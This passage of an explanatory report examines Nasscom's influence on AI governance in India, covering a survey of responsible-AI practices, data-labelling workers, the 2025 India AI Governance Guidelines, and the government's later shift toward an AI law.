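The falls may not mean much. The 2023 survey included only 64 small and medium-sized companies and 42 healthcare businesses, so a few different answers could have moved the figures by several points. In the next category down, the share of businesses taking formal steps rose from about 30% to 45%. This could mean that more companies had started work on responsible AI, but it does not show that they had finished.

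Another problem is that executives graded their own companies. In 2023 they chose one of four descriptions, ranging from mature practices to none at all. An executive might call a company's practices mature because it has a written policy, without knowing whether its engineers follow it. Nasscom also found these executives through a public call and at its own events, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

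The answers still show what executives worry about. In 2025, 56% reported hallucinations (an AI system making things up) as a risk, and 36% reported privacy violations. The most common obstacle was a lack of good data, at 43%, compared with 20% for uncertainty about regulation. But the survey cannot show whether a bank's AI system unfairly turns down loan applicants. To find that out, someone would have to test the system or look at the bank's decisions and complaints.

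### The people who label the data

AI companies rely on people to label images and text and to review what their systems produce. *The human firewall against AI exploitation*, a July 2026 editorial in The Pioneer, says India has become one of the largest suppliers of this labour. It says hundreds of thousands of Indians do this and related work, such as content moderation and customer support. It adds that Indian labour law does not specifically regulate the use of people's work to train AI.

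In February 2026 journalists asked Nasscom about the human cost of AI, after reports that women in rural India had suffered mental trauma from work meant to make AI safe for users. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, acknowledged that "there are clearly issues around conditions of the labour". But he said the much larger part of the story was that AI was creating jobs on an unprecedented scale, including for people who could not otherwise find work. He also said Nasscom took responsible AI into account, according to LexisNexis' *AI's positives outweigh human and climate impact* (2026), a repost of a news report.

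Nambiar may be right that many of these workers have few other options, but that does not answer the complaint about how the work affected them. A company can create jobs and also limit how much disturbing material each worker has to see, or pay for counselling. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Nasscom's own guidelines, in which it asks developers to consider human well-being. A month earlier, at Nasscom's conference on responsible AI, Nambiar had said that the rapid deployment of AI made responsibility and trust immediately necessary, according to Business Today (2026).

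In June, Nasscom held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with a project of the UN human rights office that works with technology companies. Government officials, academics and civil society groups also attended. According to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), the UN project called for "human rights due diligence" at every stage of an AI system's life. This means a company should look for harm to people in its own operations and its suppliers', try to prevent it, and give people a way to complain.

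Due diligence on data labelling would mean finding out who does the work, what they have to look at and whether they can refuse it. The participants discussed audits, impact assessments and complaints procedures. But the published account, which draws on a statement from Nasscom, does not mention data-labelling workers or any commitment by Nasscom's members to carry out such checks.

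## What has Nasscom asked for on AI regulation, and what did it get?

Nasscom has asked the government not to pass a general AI law for now. It wants India to rely on existing laws and on the regulators that each oversee one industry, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking. It thinks new duties should depend on how risky a use of AI is, and that companies can deal with many risks through voluntary commitments. In November 2025 Nasscom got most of this in the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework from the IT ministry (MeitY). Less than a year later, the IT minister said that AI's risks warranted a law.

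### The case against a general AI law

Nasscom's position goes back to at least 2020. That September, a government committee on AI standards proposed an "Indian AI stack", a common framework covering everything from the data an AI system uses to its algorithm. The committee also argued for auditing algorithms and discussed a "horizontal" regulator with authority over AI in every industry. Nasscom (2020) replied that the committee had not justified either idea. It pointed out that several parts of government were already working on AI regulation and asked for a way to coordinate them.

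*NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022) gives the fullest account of Nasscom's reasons. The telecom regulator had asked whether AI needed a new authority or a new law. Nasscom and DSCI replied that AI is too varied to regulate as one thing. Self-driving cars and surgical robots may both use AI, but their dangers have little in common. They argued that rules for self-driving cars should encourage safe driving and penalise the harm from unsafe driving, and that it hardly matters whether the car counts as AI. A broad legal definition of AI could also cover ordinary software by accident.

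Nasscom and DSCI also wanted India to pass a data protection law first. They proposed that officials then use the same method in every industry to find the riskiest uses of AI, and check whether existing laws covered them. The government would consider new rules only after that, and the rules should be precise and fill actual gaps. Nasscom and DSCI feared that a heavier intervention would hold back a young industry. They warned against standards unique to India, which could make it harder for Indian companies to sell abroad.

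Nasscom and DSCI did not rule out AI regulation. They called a new AI regulator "premature", but they wanted a dedicated government office to coordinate AI policy, and had not decided whether it would need its own law. They thought self-regulation could meet much of the need for oversight in the field's early years, and offered Nasscom's guide to responsible AI as an example.

The comparison of cars and robots is a good argument against one technical standard for all AI. It is a less convincing argument against any general law, because some simple duties make sense everywhere. For example, a bank, a hospital and an employer could all tell people when AI has helped make a decision about them.

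### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that wrote them. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". The committee thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the authorities can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording).

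The committee also found gaps in the law. India restricts prenatal testing to prevent sex selection, but someone could misuse medical-imaging AI to find out a foetus's sex, so the committee wanted officials to review that law. It also recommended amending the Information Technology Act to clarify what developers, deployers and users of AI must each do, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

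For many other risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures. Companies would adopt codes of practice, publish reports on their systems' risks and set up complaints procedures. The government could reward them with official recognition or access to regulatory sandboxes, where regulators relax some rules for a controlled test. But the committee said some of these measures could become mandatory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes new laws.

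The guidelines give three bodies a central role:

- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in the law.
- The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up, would test AI systems, study risks and draft standards.

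Sector regulators would still enforce the law in their own industries. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the government created the coordinating group in April 2026 under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group.

### Would existing laws be enough?

Companies do not have to follow the main duties of the DPDP Act, one of the most important existing laws, until May 2027. The committee said that the Act governs the use of people's data to train AI without their consent. Nasscom and DSCI had called a data protection law the starting point for dealing with AI's risks.

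Relying on sectoral regulators can also leave people with nobody to complain to. Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications, and it wrongly rejects a qualified woman. She might not even know that the company used AI. The committee listed unfair employment decisions among the risks of AI, but its illustrative list of responsible bodies includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance and telecoms, and no labour ministry or employment regulator.

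A general law could make the company tell her without being especially strict. The committee's survey of other countries describes South Korea's AI law, which focuses on high-impact systems and transparency and sets moderate fines.

Digital rights groups had raised broader concerns when MeitY published a draft for comment in January 2025. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) wanted India's approach to be inclusive, transparent and rooted in the constitution. IT for Change, another advocacy group, asked the government to protect human rights throughout the development and use of AI, and pointed to a European rule that makes organisations disclose their use of deepfakes. An analysis in Tech Policy Press warned that the draft's reliance on voluntary commitments, which are central to Nasscom's approach, might dilute the draft's recommendations.

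Nasscom wants the government to learn from actual incidents rather than regulate hypothetical harms, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). The committee took a similar view and proposed a national database of AI incidents. It would only encourage companies to report their own failures, without threatening penalties. This might produce more honest reports than a compulsory system. But if companies don't report, the database will list few incidents, and Nasscom will have a stronger case against a law even if AI is harming people.

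### Did the government adopt Nasscom's position?

On 7 November 2025, two days after the guidelines came out, Nasscom claimed much of the credit for them. It said the guidelines' statement that "a separate AI law is not needed at this stage" was a "near-verbatim reflection of our position". It also said the guidelines put into practice a model that the industry, led by Nasscom, had consistently proposed.

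The committee's guidelines said that no law was needed "given the current assessment of risks", but Nasscom left out this condition when it cited them. Nasscom's own position in 2022 had also been more tentative. It may have taken a firmer position in its comments on the January 2025 draft, but the government was already moving in the same direction by then.

On most of the substance, the match is close:

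| Question | Nasscom, 2020 and 2022 | Draft, January 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does India need an AI law? | Look for gaps in existing laws first | Existing laws are preferable to new ones | Not "at this stage", but perhaps later |
| Who should coordinate policy? | A dedicated government office | A permanent inter-ministerial committee | The AI Governance Group |
| What can voluntary measures do? | Address some risks while the field is young | Make AI systems more transparent | Reduce risks, though some may become mandatory |
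| How should officials identify risks? | One method for all industries | A database of AI incidents | An India-specific method and an incident database |

Nasscom asked for coordination across government in 2020. A government committee recommended an inter-ministerial body more than three years later (Mishra, *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation*), so Nasscom can fairly claim to have spoken early. But the demand was hardly controversial. Even the critical analysis in Tech Policy Press described coordination as better than a fragmented approach.

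Nasscom's comments on the draft are harder to credit with the decision against a law. In February 2025 USISPF (2025), a US-India business group, noted that the draft already preferred existing laws. The government had favoured voluntary measures even before the draft came out. In December 2024 it told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it wanted to encourage organisations to follow good practices voluntarily and that Nasscom was working with the industry on voluntary guidelines.

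Others also influenced the guidelines, or say the guidelines reflect their views. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, was among those that supported voluntary measures. BSA, the American-led software lobby, says the guidelines mirror its views. The guidelines' seven principles, such as "People First" and "Innovation over Restraint", came from a Reserve Bank of India committee. NITI Aayog had proposed an AI incident database in 2021.

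Nasscom probably had more influence before the draft came out. In November 2023, MeitY formed the subcommittee that wrote it, whose members included Debjani Ghosh, then Nasscom's president. According to the Internet Governance Project, the subcommittee aligned its principles with those of several organisations, including Nasscom. Nasscom later found that the government agreed with it, but the government was partly agreeing with a document Ghosh had helped write.

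Ghosh had moved to NITI Aayog by the time she joined the committee that wrote the final guidelines. That committee also included Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who had written the foreword to Nasscom's playbook, and Amlan Mohanty, the lawyer who favours self-regulation with incentives. But Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of Nasscom's rival iSPIRT, sat on both bodies. The membership lists don't show who wrote which recommendation, but the final committee's list includes no representative of a digital rights group.

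### Where Nasscom did less well

The final committee proposed a smaller role for industry in the coordinating body than the January draft had. The draft called for a mix of government and non-government members, partly to bring in industry expertise, and Nasscom and DSCI had also wanted a body with many kinds of stakeholders. The committee instead suggested filling the AI Governance Group with ministries, regulators and government advisers, and limiting outside experts to the advisory committee.

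Indian law generally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, provided the platform does not modify the content and meets certain other conditions. The committee also thought this protection would not apply to many AI systems that generate or modify content. A company whose chatbot produces something unlawful might therefore be unable to defend itself as a social network could.

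Copyright is the clearest case of Nasscom failing to persuade officials. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The guidelines committee favoured allowing text and data mining (using software to copy and analyse large collections of material) while protecting copyright holders. But it left the details to a separate committee under the commerce ministry.

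In December 2025 the commerce ministry's committee proposed mandatory licences instead. Under a mandatory licence, a newspaper could not stop an AI company from training on its articles, but the company would have to pay. Nasscom reportedly dissented. The proposal is a compromise of sorts, since AI companies would not have to negotiate with every owner but would pay for material that an exception would have let them use for free. Nasscom also faced organised opposition from news publishers and creators, whereas it had no comparable commercial opponent when it argued against a general AI law.

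In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models to the public in India. Nasscom had long argued against this kind of broad control. MeitY dropped the requirement within weeks, but it is unclear whether Nasscom had much to do with the change. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the revised advisory still calls for safety testing, and for labels or users' consent when a model is untested.

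The government has been less willing to rely on voluntary action against deepfakes. The guidelines committee called them a "growing menace" and proposed that a group of experts develop standards for identifying AI-generated content and that the AI Governance Group review the law. In February 2026, MeitY made platforms label synthetic content without waiting for either. Nasscom's effect on the final rules is unclear. Compulsory labels are closer to what IT for Change had asked for than to voluntary commitments, but a rule aimed at one well-known harm also fits Nasscom's preference for narrow regulation.

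### The government changes its mind

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised that a consultation paper on regulating AI would come out within a month. He wanted the paper to focus on safety and was particularly worried about deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

Some of what Vaishnaw said would have reassured Nasscom. He said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", which means building legal requirements into the technology itself, for example by having a system automatically mark every image it generates. He also said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks.

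On 23 October, Vaishnaw went further, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This was technically consistent with the guidelines, because the committee had based its advice on the risks it saw in 2025. But the committee had put new laws in its long-term plan, and the government took less than a year to start work on one.

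The paper did not appear in November. By 6 December MeitY was blaming the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper also linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. MeitY may be preparing stricter rules than it first planned, or it may need more time to keep up with the technology. Without a draft, nobody can tell whether the law would cover AI in general or only a few dangerous uses, or whether it would create a new regulator.

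Nasscom does not seem to have responded publicly to the planned law. In June, before Vaishnaw's announcement, it had called for AI governance that was "globally aligned" but "workable on the ground", according to Prokerala. Nasscom could support a narrow law on deepfakes without departing from its 2022 position, especially if officials could show that existing rules were failing. It would find a single regulator for all AI much harder to accept. It also has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with MeitY, since the ministry would help design the AI scheme Nasscom requested in November.
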